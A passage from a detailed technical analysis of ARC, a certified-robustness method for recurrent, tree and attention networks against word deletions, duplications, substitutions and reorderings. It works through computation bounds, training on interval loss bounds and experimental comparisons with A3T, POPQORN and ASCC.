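For each tight space, a table with one entry for every i and j would have on the order of N² entries, where N is the length of the sentence. A tight space fixes how often each rule applies, so only one output length i is possible for each j, and almost all the entries are empty. This leaves one box for each tight space and position j, and there are (δ₁ + 1) × ... × (δₙ + 1) tight spaces.

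Computing a box takes one step for the case in which word j stays as it is, plus at most tₖ steps for each rule. The total is therefore at most

N × (δ₁ + 1) × ... × (δₙ + 1) × (1 + t₁ + ... + tₙ).

For the 20-word sentence with two duplications and two substitutions, this gives 20 × 9 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 720. Leaving out impossible cases, such as two edits to the first word, reduces it to 495 interval steps, compared with more than 16 million ordinary steps for enumeration. At 40 words, ARC needs 1,035 steps, roughly twice as many, while the number of ways to edit the sentence grows about 17-fold.

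Zhang and colleagues state the bound as O(N · n · δ₁ × ... × δₙ). They treat the lengths tₖ as small constants, which turns the last factor above into n. They also write δₖ where the count of tight spaces has δₖ + 1. If every budget is at least 1, δₖ + 1 is at most 2δₖ, so the two products differ by a factor of at most 2ⁿ, which is a constant in the big-O bound if the number of rules is fixed.

The number of tight spaces can be much larger than the product of the δₖ. For the film-review specification Sreview, the product is 2, but there are 48 tight spaces. Adding a rule with a budget of 1 doubles the number of boxes, whereas the published formula, taken literally, implies almost no extra computation. The computation ARC needs grows linearly with the length of the sentence and exponentially with the number of different rules.

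### Bidirectional networks and trees

The backward pass of a bidirectional LSTM needs reversed rules. Zhang and colleagues reverse a rule T = (φ, f) by defining φᴿ(w) = φ(wᴿ), where wᴿ is w read backwards, and letting fᴿ(w) return the reversals of the strings in f(wᴿ). Reversal doesn't change deletion, duplication, single-word substitution or the exchange of neighbours, so only longer rules need the definition. The final layer takes one box from each direction. As with the exact sets, this also pairs states from different sentences, which is sound but makes the bounds looser.

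In a tree-LSTM, the box for S at a node v with branches v₁ and v₂ is the join, over every way to divide S into S′ and S − S′, of

TreeLSTM\*(Ĥ(S′, v₁), Ĥ(S − S′, v₂)).

In a plain LSTM, a rule uses one unit of its budget at a time, so a box has few predecessors. In a tree, the second branch is a finished piece of text that may have used any part of the budget, so a budget of exactly d for one rule can be split between the two branches in d + 1 ways. Over all the tight spaces, the number of combinations a node needs is up to the product of (δₖ + 1)(δₖ + 2)/2 over the rules. With budgets of 2 and 2, that is 6 × 6 = 36 combinations for 9 boxes. Zhang and colleagues give the simpler bound O(size of the tree · (δ₁ × ... × δₙ)²), in which the square comes from these splits.

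### Attention

Networks with attention use the states at all positions, including those in the middle of a replacement, which the sets H skip. Zhang and colleagues therefore define larger sets, G(S, i, j), which contain the state after the first i words of every string of at least i words that S can make from the first j input words. The recurrence for G records the state after each word of every replacement, which multiplies the amount of computation by the length of the longest replacement.

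ARC then joins the sets for each output position i and bounds the attention weights with a formula from Jia and colleagues. A word's weight is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all other scores are at their lower limits.

Keeping one box per position discards the edit budget. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2024) describe this problem for Transformers, which rely mainly on attention, in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*. Suppose "a" can replace "A" and "b" can replace "B", and exactly one substitution is made in the text "A B". The two possible results are "a B" and "A b". If ARC stores the numbers that attention needs for both positions and joins them across the two results, the first position covers "A" and "a" and the second covers "B" and "b". The join then contains "a b", which takes two substitutions.

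ARC-Tran avoids this by computing the weighted average one word at a time. Suppose two words have the values 10 and 2 and the unnormalised weights 1 and 3. Their average is (10 + 6)/4 = 4. Computed one word at a time, the average starts at 10. The second word then gets a share of 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75, so the new average is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. From the earlier words, each step needs only their average and total weight, so ARC can carry them as a state and keep the budget exact in S.

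This requires two further adjustments. A Transformer adds a position vector to each word's vector, and a deletion changes the positions of later words. ARC-Tran therefore adds the position vector for i to the word vector for j, which is possible because the recurrence tracks both indices. The second adjustment is needed because the two shares in the running average always add up to 1, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent. If the old average and the new value are both 1 and each share lies in [0.2, 0.8], the calculation gives [0.4, 1.6], although the answer can only be 1. Rewriting the update as old average + share × (new value − old average) gives exactly 1. ARC-Tran computes the update in this form and in the mirror-image form, and keeps the overlap of the two intervals.

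On SST2, with up to two duplications and two substitutions, a Transformer trained with ARC-Tran had a certified accuracy of 64.8% and an exhaustive accuracy of 72.7%. After ordinary training, the same network had a certified accuracy of 9.1% and an exhaustive accuracy of 63.3%. Normal accuracy was almost the same (79.2% with ARC-Tran, 79.9% with ordinary training). Zhang and colleagues present this as a prototype. The network has one attention layer and omits layer normalisation, a standard component for which they give no interval rule, and the code handles only these two edits. Adding layers would be harder, because the running average uses the last word's attention query throughout, while a second layer would need an output at every position, each with its own query and running average.

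## What certified training with ARC achieved

ARC can certify any LSTM, but the upper limit U on the loss is rarely below 0 for a network that has had ordinary training. When Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM this way on film reviews, ARC certified only 4.6% of the test sentences against two stop-word deletions and two synonym substitutions. ARC certified 72.5% after they trained the same kind of network to minimize U.

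### Training on the upper bound

ARC training minimises the same kind of weighted sum as A3T, with ARC's upper bound on the worst-case loss as the second term:

(1 − λ) × normal loss + λ × upper bound.

As in A3T, the weight λ rises gradually, here from 0. Over the same epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), a second setting, ε, also rises, which widens the sets of synonyms. At ε = 0 each set contains only the original word, so its box is a single point. For networks trained on SST2, λ and ε reach their maximum after 16 epochs and stay there for another eight. Jia and colleagues had already found that LSTM training could stall if it used the full bound too early.

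Zhang and colleagues tuned the maximum of λ separately for each type of network. For LSTMs and bidirectional LSTMs they tried values from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. For Tree-LSTMs they tried only 0.05 to 0.10, so the bound never had more than a tenth of the total weight. A maximum of 1.0 removes the normal loss from the last epochs, but the bound still covers the original sentence, which belongs to its own perturbation space.

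The maximum of ε equals the substitution budget, so it is 2 for two deletions and two substitutions and 0 for two deletions and two duplications. The second case has no synonym sets to widen, so the bound covers every permitted deletion and duplication from the start, although it has almost no weight at first.

The networks are small, with 100 entries each in the hidden state and the cell state. Training still takes a lot of computation, since bounding a 20-word sentence with two duplications and two substitutions takes 495 interval steps, compared with 20 ordinary steps in normal training. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote special code for deletion, duplication and substitution that does much of this work in parallel on a graphics processor. They used the slower general code, which accepts any transformation, only for the film-review specification Sreview.

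### Results with a budget of 2 for each edit

The main experiment compares ordinary training, training with randomly altered sentences added, training on sentences found by HotFlip, and training with ARC. Zhang and colleagues applied all four methods to an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM on SST2, and to a Tree-LSTM on SST, which has the same film reviews as parse trees with five labels instead of two. They tested three pairs of edits, each edit with a budget of 2, and also tested the LSTM on Sreview. They then used ARC to try to certify every network, regardless of training method.

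Each cell gives certified accuracy followed by exhaustive accuracy.

| Edits | Ordinary | Random | HotFlip | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LSTM** | | | | |
| Deletion, substitution | 4.6 / 68.9 | 5.5 / 74.4 | 4.3 / 74.6 | 72.5 / 77.0 |
| Duplication, substitution | 0.6 / 55.1 | 0.4 / 61.5 | 0.0 / 62.0 | 58.7 / 64.0 |
| Deletion, duplication | 1.2 / 65.2 | 0.4 / 68.3 | 0.0 / 68.7 | 69.4 / 74.6 |
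| Sreview | 21.0 / 71.0 | 30.5 / 71.7 | 34.5 / 72.9 | 74.2 / 77.1 |
| **Bidirectional LSTM** | | | | |
| Deletion, substitution | 8.2 / 68.0 | 8.7 / 72.9 | 9.2 / 73.4 | 70.9 / 77.5 |
| Duplication, substitution | 2.1 / 56.1 | 1.3 / 59.1 | 0.1 / 55.5 | 59.8 / 66.4 |
| Deletion, duplication | 6.4 / 65.5 | 4.6 / 68.6 | 0.0 / 55.7 | 66.2 / 71.8 |
| **Tree-LSTM** | | | | |
| Deletion, substitution | 4.1 / 33.8 | 1.4 / 36.4 | 1.6 / 38.4 | 30.9 / 41.9 |
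| Duplication, substitution | 0.0 / 17.9 | 0.0 / 23.0 | 0.0 / 29.0 | 17.1 / 37.6 |
| Deletion, duplication | 0.0 / 25.7 | 0.0 / 29.0 | 0.0 / 32.1 | 19.2 / 40.0 |

The LSTM row for duplication and substitution uses the figures from Zhang's thesis. The 2021 paper gave 55.4 for ARC, before Zhang corrected the code for duplications. The normal and exhaustive accuracies are the same in both versions, so Zhang apparently certified the same networks again with the corrected code.

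ARC training lowered the LSTM's normal accuracy from 84.6 to 82.5 with deletion and substitution, to 80.2 with duplication and substitution, and to 82.6 with deletion and duplication. The bidirectional LSTM lost at most 2.8 points and gained half a point in one case. The Tree-LSTM lost about four points from a baseline of only 50.3. On Sreview, the ARC-trained network's normal accuracy was 82.3, compared with 79.2 and 79.6 for the two networks trained on altered sentences.

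Zhang and colleagues report one figure for each setting and do not show how much it varies across repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two in the table could be due to chance.

### Provable robustness and actual robustness

Averaged over the ten rows, ARC training raised certified accuracy by 49 points over ordinary training, but exhaustive accuracy by only 10. It mostly made the networks' robustness easier to prove. The ordinary LSTM was already robust to deletion and substitution on 68.9% of the test sentences, but ARC could prove this for only about 7% of them. After ARC training, the network was robust on 77.0%, and ARC proved it for 94% of those.

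HotFlip training, which uses altered sentences, raised the LSTM's exhaustive accuracy on the same edits from 68.9 to 74.6, most of the way to ARC's 77.0, but did not change the model's certified accuracy. For the pairs that include duplication, ARC could certify almost nothing after HotFlip training. This kind of training does not discourage weights that inflate the intervals.

ARC's advantage over HotFlip training in exhaustive accuracy ranges from 2 points for the LSTM with duplication and substitution to 16 for the bidirectional LSTM with deletion and duplication. In the latter case, HotFlip training raised the network's accuracy under the HotFlip attack from 72.5 to 79.1 but lowered its exhaustive accuracy from 65.5 to 55.7. The network became more robust to the sentences that the attack finds but less robust to the rest. The ARC-trained network had lower accuracy under the attack, at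 76.2, but much higher exhaustive accuracy, at 71.8.

At these budgets, it is feasible to test every variant of a sentence, which proves whether the classifier is robust on it. Enumeration could prove the ordinary LSTM robust on 68.9% of the sentences without ARC. Certified training is more useful when there are too many variants to enumerate and the certified figure is the only guarantee available.

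ARC's bounds are much looser for the Tree-LSTM. ARC certified 74% of the robust sentences with deletion and substitution, and fewer than half with either pair that includes duplication. The low weight on the bound during training probably contributes, since it put less pressure on the network to keep its intervals narrow. The tree recurrence also joins far more combinations, up to 36 for the nine boxes at a node. However, the Tree-LSTM made the largest gains in actual robustness. With duplication and substitution, its exhaustive accuracy more than doubled, from 17.9% to 37.6%.

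On Sreview, ARC certified 96% of the sentences on which its network was robust, the highest share in the table. The specification has five rules and 48 tight spaces, but four of the rules match only particular phrases or punctuation marks, so most sentences probably have far fewer perturbed versions than one would expect from the number of rules.

### ARC against A3T

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that LSTMs trained with ARC are more robust than convolutional networks trained with A3T, their earlier method. The LSTMs' exhaustive accuracy was 6.8 points higher for deletion and substitution and 6.3 points higher for duplication and substitution.

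The comparison uses A3T(HotFlip), which did worse than A3T(search) in the 2020 experiments. ARC's margin over A3T(search) is 5.8 points for deletion and only 1.3 for duplication. Zhang and colleagues mention that ARC beats that version too, but don't give the figures.

The two methods also started from different networks, and the LSTM was more robust before any special training.

| Exhaustive accuracy | CNN, ordinary | CNN, A3T(search) | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, ARC |
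|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, substitution | 64.4 | 71.2 | 68.9 | 77.0 |
| Duplication, substitution | 47.9 | 62.7 | 55.1 | 64.0 |

Relative to each method's own starting point, ARC gained 8.1 points with deletion and A3T gained 6.8. With duplication, ARC gained 8.9 and A3T gained 14.8. These gains are not evidence that ARC is the better way to make a network robust, but an LSTM trained with ARC ends up at least as robust as the best A3T network and has a certificate for most sentences, which A3T does not provide.

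### Searching one edit and bounding the other

A fairer test of A3T's idea keeps the network fixed. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test by combining the methods in training, searching every variant that one edit can produce and using ARC to bound the effect of the other. At test time, ARC still certifies against both edits together, so the certificates are as valid as before. They did not test a version that searches both edits, because enumerating the whole set for every training sentence would take too long.

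The table gives the LSTM's results on SST2, with the corrected figures from the thesis for duplication.

| Training | Normal | Certified | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deletion, substitution** | | | |
| Search substitutions, bound deletions | 83.2 | 15.1 | 68.6 |
| Search deletions, bound substitutions | 81.4 | 71.1 | 75.8 |
| Bound both (ARC) | 82.5 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
| **Duplication, substitution** | | | |
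| Search substitutions, bound duplications | 82.6 | 16.8 | 66.7 |
| Search duplications, bound substitutions | 83.0 | 54.2 | 65.4 |
| Bound both (ARC) | 80.2 | 58.7 | 64.0 |

For deletion and substitution, bounding both edits gave the highest certified and exhaustive accuracy. For duplication and substitution, it gave only the highest certified accuracy. Searching the duplications and bounding the substitutions raised exhaustive accuracy by 1.4 points and normal accuracy by 2.8, but lowered certified accuracy by 4.5. Searching the substitutions and bounding the duplications gave the highest exhaustive accuracy, 66.7, but ARC could certify only 16.8% of the sentences. A user who needs a guarantee and can't enumerate the variants would choose ARC. A user who only wants a more robust classifier might prefer to combine searching and bounding, though the differences in exhaustive accuracy are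 small enough that another training run could change the order.

Bounding the substitutions seems to matter most for certification. The network trained on searched deletions and bounded substitutions was never trained with a bound that covered deletions, but ARC still certified it against both edits on 71.1% of the sentences, almost as many as after full ARC training. Presumably a network that has learned to keep intervals narrow as it processes a sentence also narrows the ones that deletions cause. Bounding only deletions doesn't help with substitutions in the same way, because every word box is then a single point and the network never trains on wide ones.

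The network trained on searched substitutions and bounded deletions had an exhaustive accuracy of 68.6, no better than ordinary training (68.9) and well below training on random alterations (74.4). Zhang and colleagues offer no reason for this result, which is hard to explain.

### Comparisons on synonym substitution

Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with other methods on substitutions alone, the only edit those methods cover. They trained bidirectional LSTMs in three ways on IMDB, a set of film reviews much longer than the sentences in SST2. The first used the interval training of Jia and colleagues. The second used ASCC, which Dong and colleagues published in 2021. ASCC encloses each word's synonyms in a convex hull and uses gradients to search for the worst point inside it. This search gives a lower bound on the worst loss, so it cannot provide a certificate. The third used ARC, with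 λ fixed at a maximum of 0.8, as Jia and colleagues had done.

| Training | Normal | Certified | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One substitution** | | | |
| Jia and colleagues | 76.8 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| ASCC | 82.8 | 0.0 | 81.5 |
| ARC | 87.7 | 77.8 | 82.6 |
| **Two substitutions** | | | |
| Jia and colleagues | 76.8 | 64.8 | 68.3 |
| ASCC | 82.8 | 0.0 | 80.8 |
| ARC | 86.3 | 71.0 | 78.2 |

ARC certified all the networks in this table, including those that other methods had trained.

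ARC beats the training method of Jia and colleagues on every measure, by more than ten points with one substitution. But the test favours ARC, because Jia and colleagues train a network to withstand synonyms at every position at once, and here it had to withstand only one or two. Training against a stronger attack than the one tested lowers accuracy, which probably explains much of that network's low accuracy of 76.8. ARC had a separate network for each number of substitutions. With unlimited substitutions the order might reverse, though Zhang and colleagues did not run that test. An LSTM that Jia and colleagues trained in 2019 had a certified accuracy of 63.0 with no limit on substitutions, only slightly below the 64.8 here for two.

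The comparison shows that if an attacker can make only one or two substitutions, training for exactly that number gives a much better classifier than training for any number of them. ARC makes such training possible because its boxes track the number of edits.

The same mismatch affects ASCC, which also trains for unlimited substitutions. The ASCC network was still more robust than the ARC-trained one with two substitutions, 80.8% against 78.2%, and only about a point behind with one. ASCC normally adjusts the word vectors during training, but Zhang and colleagues kept them fixed, so its usual version may do even better. ARC certified none of the reviews for the ASCC network, although enumeration showed that the network was robust on more than 80% of them. This was the largest gap between robustness and certification in these experiments.

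For SST2 with three substitutions, Zhang and colleagues compared ARC's LSTM with the published results of Huang and colleagues for a convolutional network. The two networks are nearly equal in actual robustness, with exhaustive accuracies of 77.9% for the LSTM and 76.5% for the convolutional network. Zhang and colleagues report this gain as 3.4 points in both the paper and the thesis, but the difference between these figures is 1.4 points. The gap in certified accuracy is much larger, with 73.3% for the LSTM and 44.5% for the convolutional network.

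Part of that gap probably comes from how the two methods handle the budget. ARC's boxes track it until the end of the sentence, while the region used by Huang and colleagues enforces it only in the first layer. The networks and their training also differ, so the figures cannot show how much each factor contributes.

### ARC against POPQORN

POPQORN (Ko et al., 2019) certifies recurrent networks after training. It replaces the non-linear parts of the network with linear upper and lower bounds, which are usually tighter than intervals. Zhang and colleagues ran ARC and POPQORN on the first 100 examples of SST2, allowing up to three synonym substitutions.

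| | Time per example | Certified, ARC-trained LSTM | Certified, ordinary LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.17 seconds | 67% | 5% |
| POPQORN | 12.7 minutes | 22% | 28% |

ARC was about 4,500 times faster than POPQORN. At POPQORN's speed, computing the bound once for each of the 67,349 training sentences in SST2 would take more than a year and a half, so POPQORN in this form is too slow to use for training.

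The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. POPQORN certifies balls around word vectors and cannot take a list of synonyms as input, so Zhang and colleagues gave each ball a radius equal to the largest distance from the word to any of its synonyms. The ball contains every point within that distance, not only the synonyms, so POPQORN had to prove more than the specification requires. It also crashed on 45 of the 100 examples for the ARC-trained network. If it had certified all 45, it would have reached 67%, the same as ARC.

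For the ordinary LSTM, with only one crash, POPQORN certified 28% and ARC 5%. POPQORN did better despite the oversized balls, which suggests that its bounds are considerably tighter than ARC's on a network not trained for certification. ARC's intervals work well mainly on networks trained to suit them. ARC would be a poor choice for certifying an existing LSTM that can't be retrained, unless the edits change the length of the sentence, since POPQORN does not cover such edits.

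With only 100 examples, the figures of 5 and 28 are also imprecise, though the gap between them is too large to be due to chance.

POPQORN was a natural method to compare with ARC in 2021, but stronger ones exist. According to *RNN-Guard* (2023), a later method called Cert-RNN, which represents sets of states by zonotopes, is more precise and faster than POPQORN. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* lists ARC alongside these two methods and PROVER, which uses polyhedra. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of ARC with Cert-RNN or PROVER. A fair comparison would again have to be limited to substitutions, because these methods handle numerical changes to the input, whereas ARC's main contribution is handling changes in input length.

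### Reuse since 2021

Zhang and colleagues published ARC's code, training scripts and trained networks, but no independent group appears to have repeated the experiments. *RNN-Guard* describes POPQORN and Cert-RNN as the only certified defences for recurrent networks, omitting ARC. The only correction to the results, for duplication and substitution, came from Zhang himself. He updated only some of the tables in the thesis, and the comparison with A3T still gives the old figure of 55.4.

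In the known reuse of ARC, also by the same group, Zhang and colleagues built ARC-Tran, their prototype for Transformers, on ARC's code. Training on the bound again raised certified accuracy far more than exhaustive accuracy. The one-layer Transformer trained with HotFlip had an exhaustive accuracy of 71.2, only 1.5 points below the one trained with ARC-Tran, but its certified accuracy was 14.2, about 51 points below.

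## Which combinations of edits stay certifiable as budgets grow

A larger budget or an additional rule gives ARC more boxes to compute and widens those boxes, which raises the upper bound on the loss. It also adds sentences to the perturbation space, but their number hardly matters in itself. The number of boxes grows slowly with the budgets and quickly with the number of rules, and free reordering produces too many to compute. The wider boxes account for much of the drop in certified accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured when they raised the budgets for duplication and substitution, although the classifier itself also became less robust.

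### The number of sentences

A 20-word sentence with five synonyms per word has about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ variants if every word may change. Interval bound propagation covers them all in 20 interval steps, one per word. Jia and colleagues certified most film reviews using this method, although the median review had 10³¹ variants.

Edits that change the length of the sentence can be just as cheap. The ARC paper does not work out the case of several edits without limits, but its recurrence covers it. If there is no limit, ARC has no reason to record how many edits a history has used, so for a plain LSTM one box for each position of the original sentence is enough. With unlimited substitution and duplication, the box after word j is the join of three results:

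- reading word j from the previous box
- reading the box of its synonyms from the previous box
- reading word j twice from the previous box

That takes four interval steps per word, or 80 for the 20-word sentence. Each word has seven options (stay, become one of five synonyms, or appear twice), so there are 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, ways to edit the sentence. A budget of 2 for each kind of edit leaves only 836,311 ways, but ARC then needs 495 steps, about six times as many.

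Conversely, intervals can fail on a tiny set. The nine variants of "to the movie" produced a false alarm in the toy network whose loss was a − b − 0.1.

### The number of boxes

ARC can combine two edit histories in one box without admitting new sentences only if both allow the same continuations, so it counts the edits used so far.

Zhang and colleagues give the amount of computation as the sentence length times a factor of n × δ₁ × ... × δₙ, where n is the number of rules. They say this factor is typically small for practical perturbation spaces and treat it as a constant. The next table compares the factor with the number of tight spaces and with the more exact limit on interval steps per word, which is the number of tight spaces times (1 + t₁ + ... + tₙ). The figures in the last two columns are calculated from ARC's recurrence and are not published results.

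| Specification | n × δ₁ × ... × δₙ | Tight spaces | Interval steps per word, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication and substitution, budgets of 2 | 8 | 9 | 36 |
| Duplication and substitution, budgets of 5 | 50 | 36 | 144 |
| Sreview | 10 | 48 | 480 |
| Character swap, deletion, insertion and substitution, budgets of 2 | 64 | 81 | 486 |
| Ten one-word replacement rules, budgets of 1 | 10 | 1,024 | 11,264 |
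| Five one-word replacement rules, budgets of 5 | 15,625 | 7,776 | 46,656 |
| Ten one-word replacement rules, budgets of 3 | 590,490 | 1,048,576 | 11,534,336 |

The claim holds for the pairs of edits in the main experiments. It also holds at larger budgets for one pair, since raising both budgets from 2 to 5 only quadruples the work. It fails when a user writes many rules. The published factor is 10 both for Sreview and for ten rules with a budget of 1, but the ten-rule specification can need more than 20 times as many steps per word as Sreview. With ten rules and budgets of 3, the factor is no longer small by any formula.

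These are worst cases, because a box stays empty if its edits cannot occur. A review without an exclamation or question mark, for example, needs only half of Sreview's 48 tight spaces. Phrase rules that rarely match therefore add little computation. Character edits that match almost everywhere don't get this reduction, and the four kinds of spelling mistake in the table could take up to 145,800 interval steps on a 300-character string.

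### Giving up a counter

A user can reduce the number of boxes by merging them. For five rules with budgets of 5, separate counters give up to 7,776 boxes per position. One shared counter for the total number of edits gives 26, since the total runs from 0 to 25, and removing the counters leaves one. Merging enlarges the set of sentences, so a certificate for the larger set still covers the original one. ARC's published equations do not include these variants, but the soundness proof still applies because merging boxes never removes a state.

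A shared counter is also the natural way to limit the total number of edits. Suppose the user wants at most five edits of any kind from the five rules. The published notation needs 126 specifications for this, one for each way of dividing five edits among the rules. One shared counter covers exactly the same sentences with six boxes per position. These boxes are wider than separate ones would be, because each contains the results of different kinds of edit.

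How much precision the certifier loses without a counter depends on how long the network retains the effect of an edit. In an invented cell whose state is a single number, h′ = r × h + e, a synonym can raise the word's value e by up to 0.2. The table gives the largest possible rise in the final state for a 20-word sentence.

| r | At most two substitutions | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
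| 0.9 | 0.38 | 1.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 4.00 |

At r = 0.5 the effect of an edit halves with every later word, so only the last few words matter and the counter barely tightens the bound. At r = 1 the state retains everything, and dropping the counter makes the bound ten times as large. A sentiment classifier has to retain "dreadful" from the opening of a review until the end, so it should be closer to r = 1, and dropping the counter should loosen the bound more as the text gets longer.

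Two earlier results fit this pattern. On the short sentences of SST2, the LSTM of Xu and colleagues had high certified accuracy even though its bounds ignored the budget. On the much longer IMDB reviews, training against unlimited substitutions gave normal accuracy almost ten points lower than ARC training with a budget of 2. The networks and training methods also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

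### Free reordering

Substitution, deletion and duplication leave the remaining words in order, so the position j determines which words are left. With reordering, j alone no longer determines this. Neither the A3T paper nor the ARC paper covers free reordering, but the same kind of recurrence applies to it.

Suppose the specification permits every order of a 20-word sentence, and the network has read five of the words. The other fifteen can follow in any order, and the order of the first five makes no difference to what can follow. The states can therefore be grouped by the set A of positions that the network has already read:

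H(A) = {LSTM(xⱼ, h) : j in A, h in H(A without j)}

starting from H(∅) = {h₀}. A 20-word sentence has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such sets. With one box for each, the interval version takes 20 × 2¹⁹, or about 10.5 million, interval steps. That is a vast saving over running the network on 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, but it is thousands of times the cost of the other edits, and a 40-word sentence would need more than 10¹² boxes.

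When all the words differ, any coarser grouping would admit new sentences. For example, if ARC merged the box for prefixes that have used "plot" but not "acting" with the box for prefixes that have used "acting" but not "plot", a prefix that has used "plot" could use it again and never use "acting".

Limiting how far words can move reduces the number of boxes. Suppose the network can read, at each step, any unread word among the w positions starting at the first unread word. Setting w = 1 keeps the original order, w = 2 allows any number of swaps between neighbours, and w = 20 allows any order for a 20-word sentence. The words already read are all those before the first unread word and any subset of the w − 1 words after it, so a sentence of n words needs (n − w + 2) × 2ʷ⁻¹ boxes.

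| Permitted orders of a 20-word sentence | Boxes | Sentences covered |
|---|---|---|
| w = 2 (exchange of neighbours) | 40 | 10,946 |
| w = 3 | 76 | 3,160,121 |
| w = 10 | 6,144 | more than 10¹³ |
| w = 20 (free reordering) | 1,048,576 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Any word of the sentence at any position | 21 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

Computation grows linearly with sentence length and exponentially with window width, so reordering over three or four words is feasible. ARC's own rules would give looser bounds for reordering. A rule that returns all orders of three words becomes one box per position, each containing all three words, so the result also covers sentences that repeat one of them.

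The last row is the extreme case. If any word may appear in any position, ARC only has to count how many words the network has read, and the whole calculation takes 20 steps. But the set is useless for most reviews. For "a great film with one bad scene", it includes "bad" repeated seven times, which a sensible classifier should call negative. The certificate then fails because the classifier really does change its answer, so tighter bounds would not help.

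A compromise, which nobody appears to have tried, is to track a few important words individually and treat the rest as interchangeable. With three tracked words out of 20, there are 2³ combinations of tracked words and 18 possible counts of the others, or 144 boxes. Each tracked word appears exactly once in every sentence, while the other words may repeat or disappear.

Even the exact version has a limit that more computation cannot remove. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words but should get opposite labels. If words can be reordered freely, each phrase is in the other's perturbation space, so no classifier can label both correctly and be robust on them.

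### How the bounds loosen as budgets grow

For the edits that ARC can handle with little computation, the remaining limit is the width of the boxes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on SST2 by certifying the LSTM they had trained with ARC for two duplications and two substitutions, using budgets δ from 1 to 5 for both edits. They ran a similar test up to δ = 3 for the LSTM trained on stop-word deletion and substitution. Beyond δ = 3, duplication and substitution produced too many sentences to enumerate.

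| | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 | δ = 4 | δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duplication, substitution** | | | | | |
| HotFlip accuracy | 71.2 | 70.0 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Exhaustive accuracy | 67.3 | 64.0 | 61.9 | – | – |
| Certified accuracy | 63.7 | 55.4 | 49.5 | 45.0 | 41.7 |
| Exhaustive minus certified | 3.6 | 8.6 | 12.4 | – | – |
| **Deletion, substitution** | | | | | |
| Exhaustive accuracy | 77.6 | 77.0 | 76.0 | – | – |
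| Certified accuracy | 75.2 | 72.5 | 72.2 | – | – |
| Exhaustive minus certified | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.8 | – | – |

With duplication, the largest perturbation space in the test set reached about 10¹⁰ sentences at δ = 5, and ARC still certified 41.7% of the test set. Certifying the whole test set took an average of 3.6 minutes on one graphics processor. Computation was not the obstacle, since the number of tight spaces grew only from 4 to 36.

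Between δ = 1 and δ = 3, certified accuracy fell by 14.2 points and exhaustive accuracy by 5.4. So a little over a third of the drop in certified accuracy comes from sentences on which the classifier really did become wrong, and the rest comes from looser bounds. The split is unknown for δ = 4 and δ = 5. But a larger budget only adds edited sentences, so exhaustive accuracy at δ = 5 cannot exceed the 61.9 measured at δ = 3. This upper limit is tighter than HotFlip's 67.6 and puts the true figure between 41.7 and 61.9.

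The duplication figures predate Zhang's correction of the code. The corrected certified accuracy at δ = 2 is 58.7, which narrows the gap at that budget from 8.6 points to 5.3. The corrected figures for the other budgets may also be higher, so the table probably overstates how fast the bounds loosen.

With deletion, certified accuracy fell by only 3 points from δ = 1 to δ = 3, and the gap to exhaustive accuracy didn't widen steadily. Both specifications include the same substitutions with the same budgets, so the difference must come from duplication and deletion or from how the two networks learned to handle them.

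Zhang and colleagues trained variants that searched one edit and bounded the other. When they searched duplications and bounded only substitutions, certified accuracy fell from 62.4% at δ = 1 to 39.7% at δ = 3, while exhaustive accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 62.7%. The gap between the two grew from 8.1 to 23.0 points, compared with 12.4 after full ARC training. With deletions in place of duplications, certified accuracy fell only 3.9 points. A network apparently has to train on bounds for duplication, but not for deletion, to keep its boxes narrow as the budget grows.

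All of these networks were trained for budgets of 2. A network trained for five duplications and five substitutions might have higher certified accuracy at δ = 5 and would probably have lower normal accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

### A weak classifier or a loose bound

The A3T experiments help to separate the two explanations because they measured the exhaustive accuracy of convolutional networks, which is computed without any bound. Zhang and colleagues took networks trained with budgets of 2 and raised one budget at a time, leaving the others at 2. The table shows how many points of exhaustive accuracy each network lost. The last column gives the smallest loss among the networks trained with ordinary training, random augmentation or HotFlip augmentation.

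| Edits in training | Budget that grew | A3T(search) | A3T(HotFlip) | Other methods, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, substitution | deletion, 1 to 4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| | substitution, 1 to 4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Duplication, substitution | duplication, 1 to 4 | 11.4 | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| | substitution, 1 to 4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| All three | deletion, 1 to 3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| | duplication, 1 to 3 | 6.9 | 12.9 | 13.0 |
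| | substitution, 1 to 3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Duplication does much more damage than the other two edits, however the network was trained. Part of the drop in ARC's curve therefore very likely comes from the classifier's weakness and would remain even with perfect bounds.

The papers don't explain why duplication is so harmful. One possible explanation is that duplication can occur in more places than deletion, which creates more variants that the classifier could misclassify. The A3T experiments deleted only "and", "the", "a", "to" and "of". A 20-word sentence with three of these words has 4, 7, 8 and 8 variants as the deletion budget goes from 1 to 4. Duplication can apply to any word, so the same budgets give 21, 211, 1,351 and 6,196 variants.

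The number of places where an edit applies can't be the whole explanation, because substitution also applies in many places and does little damage. In these experiments, though, substitution could change a word only to its closest synonym, which should move the word vector very little. Duplication can repeat "terrible" or "not", which may make the network score the sentence as much more negative. Duplication also shifts the later words, but that is a less likely cause, since deletion shifts them too.

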